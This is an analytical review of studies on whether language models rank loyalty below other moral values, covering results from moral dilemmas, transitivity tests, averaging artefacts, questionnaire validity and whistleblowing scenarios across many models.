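|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | Fairness, 79% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | Fairness, 82% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | Fairness, 68% | 4% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | Authority and sanctity, 47% | 4% |
| Claude 3 | 16% | Authority, 30% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37% | Authority, 69% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51% | Authority and fairness, 70% | 6% |
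| Llama 3.1 405B | 53% | Fairness, 76% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 32% | Fairness, 61% | 4% |

Loyalty falls 14 to 32 percentage points below the next lowest foundation, a gap far too large to be chance with 1,079 dilemmas. The exception in the six-way choices is Llama 3 70B, which picked the loyal action in 6% of dilemmas and the sanctity action in 3%.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also give results for four of the models when they chose between two actions. Loyalty lost to every rival in all four:

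| Loyalty's rival | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 16% | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Fairness | 26% | 22% | 20% | 17% |
| Liberty | 32% | 24% | 24% | 27% |
| Authority | 31% | 29% | 30% | 29% |
| Sanctity | 36% | 30% | 33% | 38% |

Each figure is the share of dilemmas in which the model chose the loyal action. If we rank one foundation above another whenever a model chose it more often, the results for all 15 pairs form a single complete order for each of the four models, with care first and loyalty last. However, such totals can hide inconsistent answers.

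This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view. The researchers shuffled the options and randomly sampled reworded versions of the questions, so neither the order of the options nor the phrasing of one version explains the result. They call the similarity between models "striking" and suggest that it comes from training data, because the shared profile roughly matches the morality of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, but they did not test that explanation. Every model chose from the same options, which GPT-4o wrote, so a weakness in the loyal options would also make the models look alike.

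Kirgis found that models rank the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people do, although they judge breaches of loyalty less severely than people do. A model that ranks loyalty low may therefore be ranking it much as people would.

### Where the order gives way

The second main finding of Jotautaitė and colleagues is that models' preferences change with the format of the question, and they do not themselves conclude that models have a firm ranking. When GPT-4o judged each action alone, it accepted the sanctity action in 83% of dilemmas and the fair action in 68%. When it had to choose one of six actions, it chose sanctity in only 7% and fairness in 33%. Llama 3 70B chose authority from the six more often than any other foundation (37%), but authority tied with fairness for second lowest when the model judged each action separately. The researchers rate GPT-4o as the most consistent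 of the nine models across formats and Llama 3 70B as the least.

Both examples concern the middle and top of the ranking. Loyalty's place at the bottom is steadier, but it also slips when models choose between three actions. Ten of the 20 possible triples include loyalty, which gives 40 results across the four models. Loyalty comes last in 35 of them, ties for last in one and overtakes another foundation in four:

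| Model | Options | Loyalty | Foundation it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Care, liberty, loyalty | 30% | Liberty, 26% |
| GPT-4o | Care, liberty, loyalty | 27% | Liberty, 26% |
| Claude 3 | Care, loyalty, sanctity | 26% | Sanctity, 25% |
| Claude 3.5 | Fairness, loyalty, sanctity | 26% | Sanctity, 24% |

With 1,079 dilemmas, the margin of error on each of these gaps is about four and a half points, so none of the four reversals is clearly different from a tie. But even a tie is odd, because GPT-3.5 had preferred liberty to loyalty by 68% to 32% when it chose between just those two.

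The three-way results contain a more serious problem. Suppose GPT-3.5 had a fixed order of preference in each dilemma. It could then choose loyalty from care, liberty and loyalty only in dilemmas where it also prefers loyalty to care. In the two-way test it preferred loyalty to care in 16% of dilemmas, so it should choose loyalty from the three in 16% at most. It did so in 30%. The same thing happens in all four models whenever care is one of the three options:

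| Model | Loyalty chosen over care alone | Loyalty chosen from care and one other rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 26–30% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 23–27% |
| Claude 3 | 17% | 21–26% |
| Claude 3.5 | 15% | 20–24% |

Adding another option should not make models choose loyalty more often. The models may have answered many of the three-way questions more or less at random, or by position, which would pull every share towards a third. But about half of GPT-4o's answers would have to be random to raise loyalty from 13% to 23%, and there is no similar pull towards 17% in the six-way choices, where loyalty gets 3 to 6%. The cause is perhaps as likely to be a fault in the three-way test as real indecision in the models. Either way, the three-way percentages are a poor guide to how much weight a model gives loyalty.

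Across these formats, loyalty nearly always ranks last, or close enough to last that the difference could be noise. But how often models accept the loyal action varies widely, even between versions from the same company. Acceptance fell from 24% in Claude 2 to 16% in Claude 3, then rose to 37% in Claude 3.5, while loyalty stayed last throughout. Loyalty's rank is therefore a weak predictor of whether a model will accept a loyal action.

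### Everyday dilemmas

Evidence from everyday situations is less clear. In the abstract of *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu and colleagues say that, in terms of moral foundations theory, models are best described as preferring "care over loyalty". They make a weaker claim in the results section, where they report that the models have similar preferences on care, authority and purity. On loyalty, they single out only Mixtral 8x7B, which neglected it more than the other models did, and they give no number for loyalty in the section's text.

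The results section reports that all six models favour self-expression over survival and select against ambition and friendliness. It would probably also have reported a strong shared tendency to sacrifice loyalty if there were one, but it does not. Mixtral, the exception, is also a weak basis for a claim about loyalty, because it answered only about 75% of the dilemmas even after the researchers told it that it must pick one action.

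These everyday dilemmas also give a reason not to overgeneralise the result on truth and loyalty. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B tended to choose against truthfulness in them, with an average score of −7.9%, while the other models favoured it by about 9%. Both are also among the 11 models behind the 93% preference for truth over loyalty. The findings are compatible because truthfulness in the everyday dilemmas competes with care, safety and many other values. A model that picks truth over loyalty therefore does not necessarily put truth first in general, and it may pick truth for reasons specific to the truth-versus-loyalty dilemmas, such as how often the loyal option involves covering something up.

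Chiu and colleagues checked the reliability of their results by giving GPT-4-turbo 100 of the dilemmas five times. It chose the first option, which was always to take the proposed action, in an average of 45.6 dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one, so the total hardly changed between runs. They did not vary the wording or the order, which caused most of the inconsistency in studies that did.

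### Growth and connection in advice from models

Language models generated all the dilemmas discussed so far. *Growth First, Care Second?* uses problems that people posted on Reddit when they wanted advice. It covers 5,728 posts from four forums: 3,095 from one for women, 1,760 from one on careers, 484 from one on friendship and 389 from one for men. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose between the two options that each poster was considering.

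The researchers derived their categories of values from the posts rather than from a theory. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, which produced 2,288 different values. The researchers grouped similar values in stages, first into 175 clusters, then into 33, and finally into four: Exploration & Growth, Achievement & Impact, Security & Stability, and Benevolence & Connection. For each pair of categories, they calculated how often a model chose one over the other, then averaged the three results for each category to get its winning rate.

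Benevolence & Connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models, significantly below each of the other categories. Exploration & Growth beat it in every forum, although the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek in the men's forum. When the researchers swapped the two options, the models made the same choice in about 92.5% of cases, so the order of the options explains little of this pattern.

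Supporters of the low-ranking view could read this as new evidence from newer models, although Benevolence & Connection is much broader than loyalty. Loyalty is one part of it. For example, the researchers placed the original value "Perseverance in Love" in a cluster called "Loyalty in Relationship", then in "Commitment", and then in Benevolence & Connection. The category also contains care for others and the upkeep of social bonds in general. Any of these could explain a low winning rate for the whole category, and the published comparison does not separate them.

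Combining care and loyalty in one category also fits badly with the earlier results. In the dilemmas of Jotautaitė and colleagues, the two are at opposite ends of the ranking, but here models favor the alternative over the combined category. Perhaps loyalty lowers the category's ranking, or perhaps models treat care differently when the alternative is the poster's own career or safety. The posts may also be a biased sample, because people who ask strangers whether to leave a friend or partner often have good reasons to leave. Advising them to leave doesn't necessarily show that a model ranks loyalty low.

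### Telling the model to put loyalty first

A low default rank would matter less if users could easily change it. Yuan and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as a statement that loyalty is more important than truth, and requiring the model to follow it. They counted how often a model changed its original choice when the stated preference conflicted with it. They also showed the model worked examples that all favoured one value, without stating the preference.

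| Model | Changed its choice after a stated preference | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 76.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 40.0% |

These figures pool all four conflicts. Mistral 7B had the highest rate after a stated preference, at 85.4%. Several examples worked better than one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 13.6% of its choices after one example and 44.1% after five. Ten examples worked slightly better than five for some models but worse for Qwen2 72B.

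Compliance also depended on the conflict. The researchers report that models followed the stated preference almost perfectly on truth against loyalty, but only about 60% of the time on the individual against the community. The most lopsided preference in the study, between truth and loyalty, was therefore also among the easiest to override. This makes it look more like a default that applies when no one has given instructions than a commitment that models keep when told otherwise.

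Chiu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their attempts to steer GPT-4-turbo were mostly ineffective. They wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, based on principles in OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. For each principle, one prompt favoured the values behind it and another favoured the opposing values. Both prompts for the principle of protecting people's privacy made the model choose privacy more often, even the one meant to favour disclosure. The same happened with the principle of not trying to change anyone's mind.

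Several differences could explain the disagreement. The successful instruction named the two values in the dilemma and required the choice to follow it. The system prompts described more general values, and each side of the dilemmas involved many values. The failed attempts also rest on very few cases. For the principle about changing minds, GPT-4-turbo's choices before any steering included only three instances of the supporting values and two of the opposing ones, so a couple of different answers could reverse the result. None of the failed attempts concerned loyalty. For loyalty, the available evidence suggests that a direct instruction works, at least for 2024 models.

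### Models of 2026

None of the studies above tested a model released in 2026. Zhang and colleagues did, and at first sight their results contradict the view. Across ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, loyalty came second of the five original foundations:

| Foundation | Average Elo rating across ten models |
|---|---|
| Authority | 1,019 |
| Loyalty | 1,009 |
| Fairness | 1,005 |
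| Care | 994 |
| Sanctity | 972 |

Loyalty ranked first in Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Flash, and its lowest rank was fourth, in Qwen3-Max. Sanctity ranked last in all ten models. The differences are small. By the Elo formula, a loyalty act rated 1,009 should beat a care act rated 994 about 52% of the time.

These ratings, however, show which people the models judged morally better, which is different from choosing between a loyal and a caring action. The 229 acts describing those people include good and bad ones, and 94 come from the moral foundations vignettes, which describe wrongs. If a model treats disloyalty as a minor wrong, it will tend to rate a disloyal person above a cruel one, which raises loyalty's average. A high average could therefore mean either that the model treats disloyalty as minor or that it rates loyal people very highly, and the average alone cannot distinguish between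 the two.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues described each person by two acts and balanced the good and bad acts across the foundations. People whose description included a loyalty act scored about 10 Elo points higher than the separate ratings of their acts predicted, while those with a care act scored about 9 points lower. This is a slight sign that loyalty counts for more when judging a person overall than when judging a single act. But 10 points raise the chance of winning an even match only from 50% to about 51%.

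These results don't confirm the earlier ones, and they are too different in kind to refute them. Giving the six-way dilemmas to the same ten models would be a much better test of whether loyalty still ranks last. Even that test would require the models' choices to be orderly enough to support a ranking, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that only GPT-5.2 came close to this among the widely used models it covers.

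## The view that models have no stable ranking of moral values

Anyone who claims that a model ranks loyalty low assumes that the model has a stable ranking of values. Some researchers doubt this. They argue that models' preferences often violate transitivity, which a ranking requires, and that even models with transitive preferences often produce a different ranking when the options appear in a different order.

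Katelyn Wasson, Kiwon Song and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Do large language models rank moral values?* with a model that has to choose between three military targets. Hitting the first would make civilians watch enemy soldiers die, which breaches care. Hitting the second would destroy an ally's tank, which breaches loyalty, and hitting the third would destroy a religious site, which breaches sanctity. If the model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third and the third worse than the first, no set of wrongness scores can reproduce its judgments. Loyalty then has no rank among the three values, just as paper has none in rock, paper, scissors. The model might still give a sensible reason for each choice.

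The argument is a bigger problem for claims about loyalty's rank than for claims about a single pair of values. A model can prefer truth to loyalty in nearly every dilemma even if its other preferences form a cycle.

### Seven principles in 126 pairs

Wasson and colleagues tested five models released in 2025: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They used seven moral principles, namely loyalty, authority, sanctity, fairness, liberty, physical care and emotional care. For each principle they took six of the moral foundations vignettes and sorted them into six blocks, from the most to the least severe according to human ratings. In the most severe block, the loyalty vignette is about a US ambassador who jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans, and the physical care vignette is about a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats. (Loyalty breaches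 are milder than physical care breaches in every block, which can affect loyalty's place in a ranking but not whether a ranking exists.)

Seven principles make 21 pairs per block, so the six blocks contain 126 pairs. For each pair, the researchers showed the model two numbered situations and told it to answer only with the number of the morally worse one. They presented each pair twice, swapping the order of the situations the second time.

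A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picking one. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" before the model picked, so they did not need to repeat the questions to see how often it gave each answer. If a model gave "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.27, they divided each by the total of 0.99 to get 0.73 and 0.27. In every model, the two answers together had at least 98% of the probability on average, so leaving out the other tokens discarded little.

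This produced 60 choice sets (five models, six blocks and two presentation orders), each with 21 probabilities.

### Three tests of transitivity

Because a model's choices are probabilistic, researchers have to decide how much inconsistency to allow in a ranking. Wasson and colleagues used three criteria. In the formulas below, P(x, y) is the probability that the model judges x worse than y.

```
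Weak utility model:
  a ranking exists such that P(x, y) ≥ 0.5 whenever x ranks above y

High certainty model:
  a ranking exists such that P(x, y) ≥ 0.9 whenever x ranks above y

General random utility model:
  weights on the possible rankings exist, adding up to 1, such that
  P(x, y) = total weight of the rankings that place x above y
```

The first two tests assume that the model has one ranking and sometimes departs from it. The weak test allows departures up to half the time on any pair, and the high certainty test up to a tenth. The random utility test assumes that the model has several rankings and draws one of them for each judgment. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and the researchers used a computer to search for weights on these rankings that reproduce all 21 probabilities.

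With only three principles, the random utility test comes down to one inequality, which must hold whichever principles we call x, y and z:

```
P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1
```

Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. The rankings that do both have a total weight of at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1, so P(x, z) must be at least that large.

A model can pass either the weak test or the random utility test and fail the other. Suppose it always judges a care violation worse than a loyalty violation, and a loyalty violation worse than a sanctity violation, but judges the care violation worse than the sanctity violation only half the time. It passes the weak test, which requires a probability of at least 0.5, but fails the random utility test, because any ranking that puts care above loyalty and loyalty above sanctity must also put care above sanctity. If the three probabilities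 are instead 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the model fails the weak test because its majority judgments form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings can produce them. Similarly, a majority of voters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though each voter has a consistent ranking.

### Results of the tests

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
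| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total passes | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

No model passed any of the tests in all 12 of its choice sets. The models failed even the weak test, which is the most favourable to them, 40% of the time. DeepSeek usually had a ranking, but it was never decisive.

However, 36 passes is far more than chance would produce. There are 2,097,152 ways to pick a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them are transitive, so a model that chose at random would pass the weak test about once in 400 sets. The failing sets are also close to transitive. Seven principles form 35 groups of three, and random choices would make about nine of these groups cyclic. In 15 of the 24 failing sets only one group is cyclic, and the worst set has five. A set can fail because a single probability is 0.49 instead of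 0.51.

The low pass rate on the random utility test is also weaker evidence than it looks. Llama 4's one decisive ranking, with every probability at 0.9 or above, failed this test. If a model prefers A to B and B to C with probability 1, but A to C with probability 0.9, its order is clear, yet no mixture of rankings matches those probabilities exactly.

One failure does look like a real cycle. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both failed on the second block, in both presentation orders, because of the same three vignettes: a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says he would never buy an American product. Since the cycle appears in both orders, neither model consistently ranks loyalty relative to authority and emotional care in that block.

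### Loyalty's place when the order is reversed

Swapping the two situations changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In eight of them, it changed whether the model passed the weak test. Only GPT-5.2's third and fourth blocks produced the same full ranking both times. In the other two unchanged cases, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek, the same cycle appeared both times.

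Wasson and colleagues list every ranking they found. The following table shows how the loyalty breach ranked among the seven, where 1 means the model judged it the worst and 7 the least bad. Each number comes from one block that had a ranking.

| Model | Loyalty's place, original order | Loyalty's place, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7, 6, 6, 7 | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 |
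| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6, 7, 7 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7, 6, 7 | 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6, 7, 7 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek put loyalty in one of the last two places in all 19 of their rankings, whatever the order. The other three models, Gemini, Grok and Llama 4, put it in one of the last two places in every ranking from the original order and in one of the top three in every ranking from the reversed order. Someone who had tested these three models in only one order would have concluded that they care either little or a lot about loyalty, depending on which order they used.

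The reason seems to be that the three models often choose by position. When the order was reversed in the fifth block, Gemini favoured the same number, and therefore a different vignette, in 20 of the 21 pairs. A model that chooses this way can still pass a transitivity test. If every pair lists the principles in one consistent sequence, always answering "1" produces a perfect ranking. The comparison with coin tosses is therefore less impressive for these three models, and their 17 passes are poor evidence that they rank moral values.

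Supporters of the low-ranking view can answer that loyalty and authority take the last two places in 20 of the 36 rankings, according to Wasson and colleagues, though a count of the rankings they list gives 22. By chance, this would happen in one ranking out of 21, or fewer than two out of 36. A standard significance test would exaggerate the result, because the rankings are not independent (the same models judged the same vignettes twice). The result also depends heavily on presentation order. Of the 22 cases, 15 come from the original order and seven from the reversed one. All seven belong to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, so the reply works for those two models but not for the other three.

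Order effects also occur outside these vignettes. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) found that earlier models showed a strong position bias and poor transitivity when ranking options unrelated to morality. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), audits of moral, cultural and political tests have found that the order, wording and labels of the answers can all change the results.

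*CCD-Bench* (2025) seems to be an exception, but position habits could still have affected its results. It gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten possible answers, each representing a group of cultures, and rotated the answers through the ten positions. The relation between an answer's position and how often models chose it was negligible, between 0.05 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). But rotating answers, like shuffling them, does not remove a position habit, and because these figures pool all 17 models, opposite habits could cancel out. Even in the pooled data, when models chose the answer for Confucian Asia, it was in first position 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect.

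### The averaging artefact

Researchers usually average a model's answers before they rank its values. Averaging can produce a neat ranking that the model never used. Suppose a model judges two sets of vignettes about care, loyalty and sanctity, with the following invented probabilities:

| Judgment | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care breach worse than loyalty breach | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
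| Loyalty breach worse than sanctity breach | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Sanctity breach worse than care breach | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

In set 1, the model judges care violations worse than loyalty violations, loyalty worse than sanctity, and sanctity worse than care, so its judgments form a cycle. In set 2, all three probabilities are below 0.5, so the cycle runs in reverse. The averages, however, make care worse than both of the others and sanctity worse than loyalty (0.55), so someone who saw only the last column would report that the model ranks care first, sanctity second and loyalty last.

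Both sets also fail the random utility test. When three judgments form a cycle, as these do, the test requires their probabilities to add up to between 1 and 2. The sum is 2.1 in set 1 and 0.9 in set 2. The average of the two sets passes, with a sum of 1.5.

Wasson and colleagues found this effect when they averaged each model's 12 choice sets. Four of the five models then passed both the weak and the random utility tests, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the random utility test after averaging, although none of its separate sets had. Averaging made Llama 4's choices less consistent. None of its separate sets had more than five cyclic groups of three, but its averaged choices had 11, slightly more than coin tosses would produce.

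Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking an illusion and report that, for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. This is true of DeepSeek and Grok but not of GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is identical to the one they list for its fourth block in both presentation orders.

Averaging a model's judgments over different vignettes can hide how those judgments differ from one vignette to another, but averaging over the two orders of the same pair is a standard way to remove position bias. If a model judges a care breach worse than a loyalty breach with probability 0.9 when care comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average of 0.6 may reflect a slight but real tendency to judge the care breach worse, along with a strong position bias. The averaged ranking would then be real but nearly useless for predicting an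 answer, because a user asks in only one order.

The artefact weakens some of the evidence for the low-ranking view more than the rest. Jotautaitė and colleagues pooled the choices from all their dilemmas, so their neat rankings could come partly from averaging. The artefact affects Yuan and colleagues' results less, because they counted a choice only if the model made it under all four versions of the prompt.

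### Questionnaire answers and vignette ratings

A model's concern for loyalty should presumably show up in more than one kind of test. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 68 of the moral foundations vignettes. They ran each model 200 times, with the questionnaire first in half the runs, and kept 189 valid runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. They also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2, which did not produce enough usable answers.

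Within each test, the models were roughly as consistent as people, except for Claude on the questionnaire. The table shows internal consistency averaged over the foundations, where the maximum is 1.

| Respondent | Questionnaire | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The models' questionnaire scores were almost unrelated to their vignette ratings. The scores explained less than 8% of the variation in ratings for most foundations and about 10% at most, compared with between 17% and 38% in people, depending on the foundation. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models behave like hypocrites, endorsing values in the abstract that they do not apply to particular cases.

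Loyalty is a partial exception. It was the only foundation for which GPT-4's questionnaire score significantly predicted its ratings of the matching vignettes. But all the questionnaire scores together explained under 5% of the variation in GPT-4's loyalty ratings. Claude's loyalty ratings were linked to its purity score instead.

This study is weaker evidence of instability than it seems. The human figures come from people with different values, so those who score high on loyalty can also be those who condemn disloyalty most. Nunes and colleagues treated each run of one model as a separate respondent. If GPT-4 had fixed values, its runs would differ only by chance, and there is no reason to expect chance variation on the questionnaire to match chance variation on the vignettes. A completely consistent model could therefore fail this test. The models did answer both tests in one conversation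 and could have matched their later answers to their earlier ones, but a model can have fixed values without doing so. Comparing many models would be fairer, since models from different companies may differ in how much they value loyalty.

### The structure of survey answers

Psychologists treat a questionnaire score as a measure of a trait only if answers to the items group together as the theory predicts. They check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain why people who agree with one item tend to agree with others. Answers to the loyalty items, for example, should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to the care items.

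Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, applied this check to personality questionnaires. The human answers largely fitted the theory, but the researchers found neither the predicted structure nor any other meaningful one in the models' answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave models many different personas to imitate, which should create the differences between respondents that repeated runs lack. The answers still did not reproduce the five personality factors found in people.

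High internal consistency does not rule this problem out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models agreed with both statements and their opposites, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. The factor model derived from human answers fitted these answers very badly, even where internal consistency looked good. A habit of agreeing would also raise loyalty scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, because all its loyalty items are worded in favour of loyalty. It might not change loyalty's rank, since it would raise scores for the other foundations in the same way.

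Other researchers do find structure, though it differs from the human kind. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analyses the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires and finds that one dimension accounts for 47.1% of the differences between models. So models differ systematically, but perhaps mostly in one general respect instead of in loyalty, care and fairness separately. The method of measurement may also matter. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that inferring values from text a model writes freely largely reproduced the structure of Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle with compatible values next to each other.

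This evidence bears only indirectly on loyalty, since most of these studies are about personality. A missing factor structure also does not show that a model has no ranking. A model could always rate cruelty as worse than disloyalty even if its six answers about loyalty had little in common. The human standard also varies, since Atari and colleagues found the American division into individualizing and binding foundations in few other nations. The evidence does undermine the assumption that a model's questionnaire score measures the same trait as a person's.

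### Reasoning, Claude and more capable models

Wasson and colleagues ran all five models with reasoning switched off because they could not read the token probabilities after a model had reasoned. They acknowledge that models can give different answers when allowed to elaborate, and leave open whether reasoning would make moral choices more transitive.

Reasoning before answering would probably make models' moral rankings more stable, judging by choices of other kinds. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that the models complied more often when they could think before answering. They consider models without reasoning too incoherent to have a usable set of preferences in economic tasks. If the same holds for moral choices, Wasson and colleagues, who tested these models without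 reasoning, did so when the models were least likely to have a ranking. But a model can satisfy the axioms in economic tasks by calculating which option pays more on average, and no such calculation exists for weighing a betrayal against an insult.

The need for token probabilities also excluded Claude, whose maker does not provide them. This is unfortunate because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent of the models that Yuan and colleagues compared across four prompts. Researchers could test Claude by asking each question many times and counting the answers. This would cost more, but it would also let Claude reason before answering.

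More capable models may also have more consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes described in text, and reports that as models scale up, their preferences become more transitive and they have clear preferences over more outcomes. GPT-5.2's lead over the other models in the moral test fits this trend. However, the outcomes in the study were states of the world, not moral wrongs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also points out that the study's method treats remaining inconsistency as random variation, so it would miss a model whose preferences change systematically with how a question is asked.

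*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) also suggests that cycles are not inevitable. It found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models generally satisfied transitivity in choices that did not concern morality. All three researchers also co-authored the moral test, in which Llama 4 did worst. Moral vignettes may be harder to rank than other options, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

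### Transitivity and order effects in people

Wasson and colleagues note that people's moral judgments also shift with the order and wording of the cases, and they consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. Order effects alone therefore cannot show that models lack values, unless we would say the same of people.

Language models passed the high certainty test of transitivity only eight times out of 60, but this does not distinguish them from people. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) gave 28 people a similar task. Everyone's choices were consistent with both the weak and the random utility models, but the stricter high certainty version, which allows few errors, fitted people poorly too.

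The comparison is not quite fair to the models, though. Researchers must estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated answers, and the statistical test allows for error in those estimates. The models' probabilities are exact, so a deviation of just 0.01 can count as a failure. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that claims of intransitivity in individuals require "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt". By that standard, many of the failing sets with a single cycle would probably not count against a person. Estimating a person's probabilities also involves pooling answers, and after pooling, four of the five models passed both tests too.

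A model may also have several rankings, with different prompts bringing out different ones. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a mixture of coherent orderings can look like incoherence, just as consistent voters can produce an inconsistent majority. The random utility test looks for a mixture only within one choice set, where the wording of the prompt never varies, so the 13 passes out of 60 do not rule out several rankings for moral choices. A model that used one ranking when a loyalty breach came first and another when it came second could pass in each order separately, as Grok did in its fourth block once the order was reversed.

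## The view that the weight of loyalty depends on relationship, persona and language

People weigh loyalty differently depending on who is involved, and models might do the same. If a model reports a stranger but protects a brother, the relationship explains the difference. On the third view, much of the variation in models' answers about loyalty is systematic and depends on the relationship in the story, the character the model plays or the language of the prompt. Loyalty could still rank low on average, but the average would hide these differences.

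### Whistleblowing in people

Psychologists study the weight of loyalty with the whistleblower's dilemma, in which someone who learns of wrongdoing must decide whether to report it. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, describe this as a conflict between fairness, which favours reporting, and loyalty, which favours silence. West, Huff and Saldana (2023) studied reporting by witnesses in *Crime severity, relational distance, and bystander reporting*. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that people report more often when the wrongdoing is serious and less often when the wrongdoer is close to them, and that loyalty is a main factor when they keep quiet.

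Researchers can therefore test whether models are less likely to report someone close and more likely to report a severe offence. The human findings do not show what a witness ought to do. Many people think they owe a sister something they don't owe a stranger, while others would call it favouritism to treat her differently.

### A stranger, a friend or a relative

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tests both predictions on six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. In each prompt, someone witnesses an assault, burglary or fraud at one of four levels of severity. The mildest fraud adds $20 to a travel expense claim, and the worst adds $20,000 to a department's travel budget. The wrongdoer is a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The model answers one of three questions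 with yes or no and gives a reason.

Four levels of severity, four degrees of closeness and three questions make 48 combinations. The researchers prepared 27 prompts for each by varying the crime and the wording, for a total of 1,296.

| Question | What it asks for | Average reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it right to report it?" | A moral judgment | Above 90% |
| "Do people report it?" | A prediction | Around 50% |
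| "Do you report it?" | The model's own decision | Above 90% |

In all six models, reporting rose with severity and fell with closeness, whichever question the researchers asked. But closeness affected the models' predictions far more than their other answers. When asked what is right, every model had a median reporting rate above 90%, and closeness had little influence.

In one case given to o3-mini, the witness's best friend commits a burglary. The model answered that reporting it was right because of property rights, safety and justice, and that personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. When the question was whether people do report in this case, it answered no, and mentioned loyalty and the conflict of betraying a close friend.

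"Inconsistency", the researchers' term for the gap between predictions and decisions, seems too strong. A person can believe without contradiction that most people would protect a friend and that doing so is wrong. The gap shows that these models can describe how loyalty influences people without giving it much weight in their own choices. That fits the view that loyalty ranks low at least as well as the view that its weight depends on context.

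The wording of the third question may explain part of the result. The wrongdoer is a friend or relative of the witness, but the question is "Do you report it?" On a literal reading, the model is neither the witness nor the wrongdoer's friend. A model has no family, so it must either imagine being a person or answer as an outsider, who owes the wrongdoer no loyalty. A more useful test would have a witness ask the model for advice about his own brother.

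Reporting was also always the "yes" answer, and "yes" always came first. A habit of agreeing would therefore raise the reporting rate, and the researchers did not ask the reverse question, whether it is right to keep quiet. Such a habit can't explain the whole gap, since the models answered "no" to about half of the prediction questions. (DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave no usable answer to 18% of the questions about its own decision, so its figure there is less certain.)

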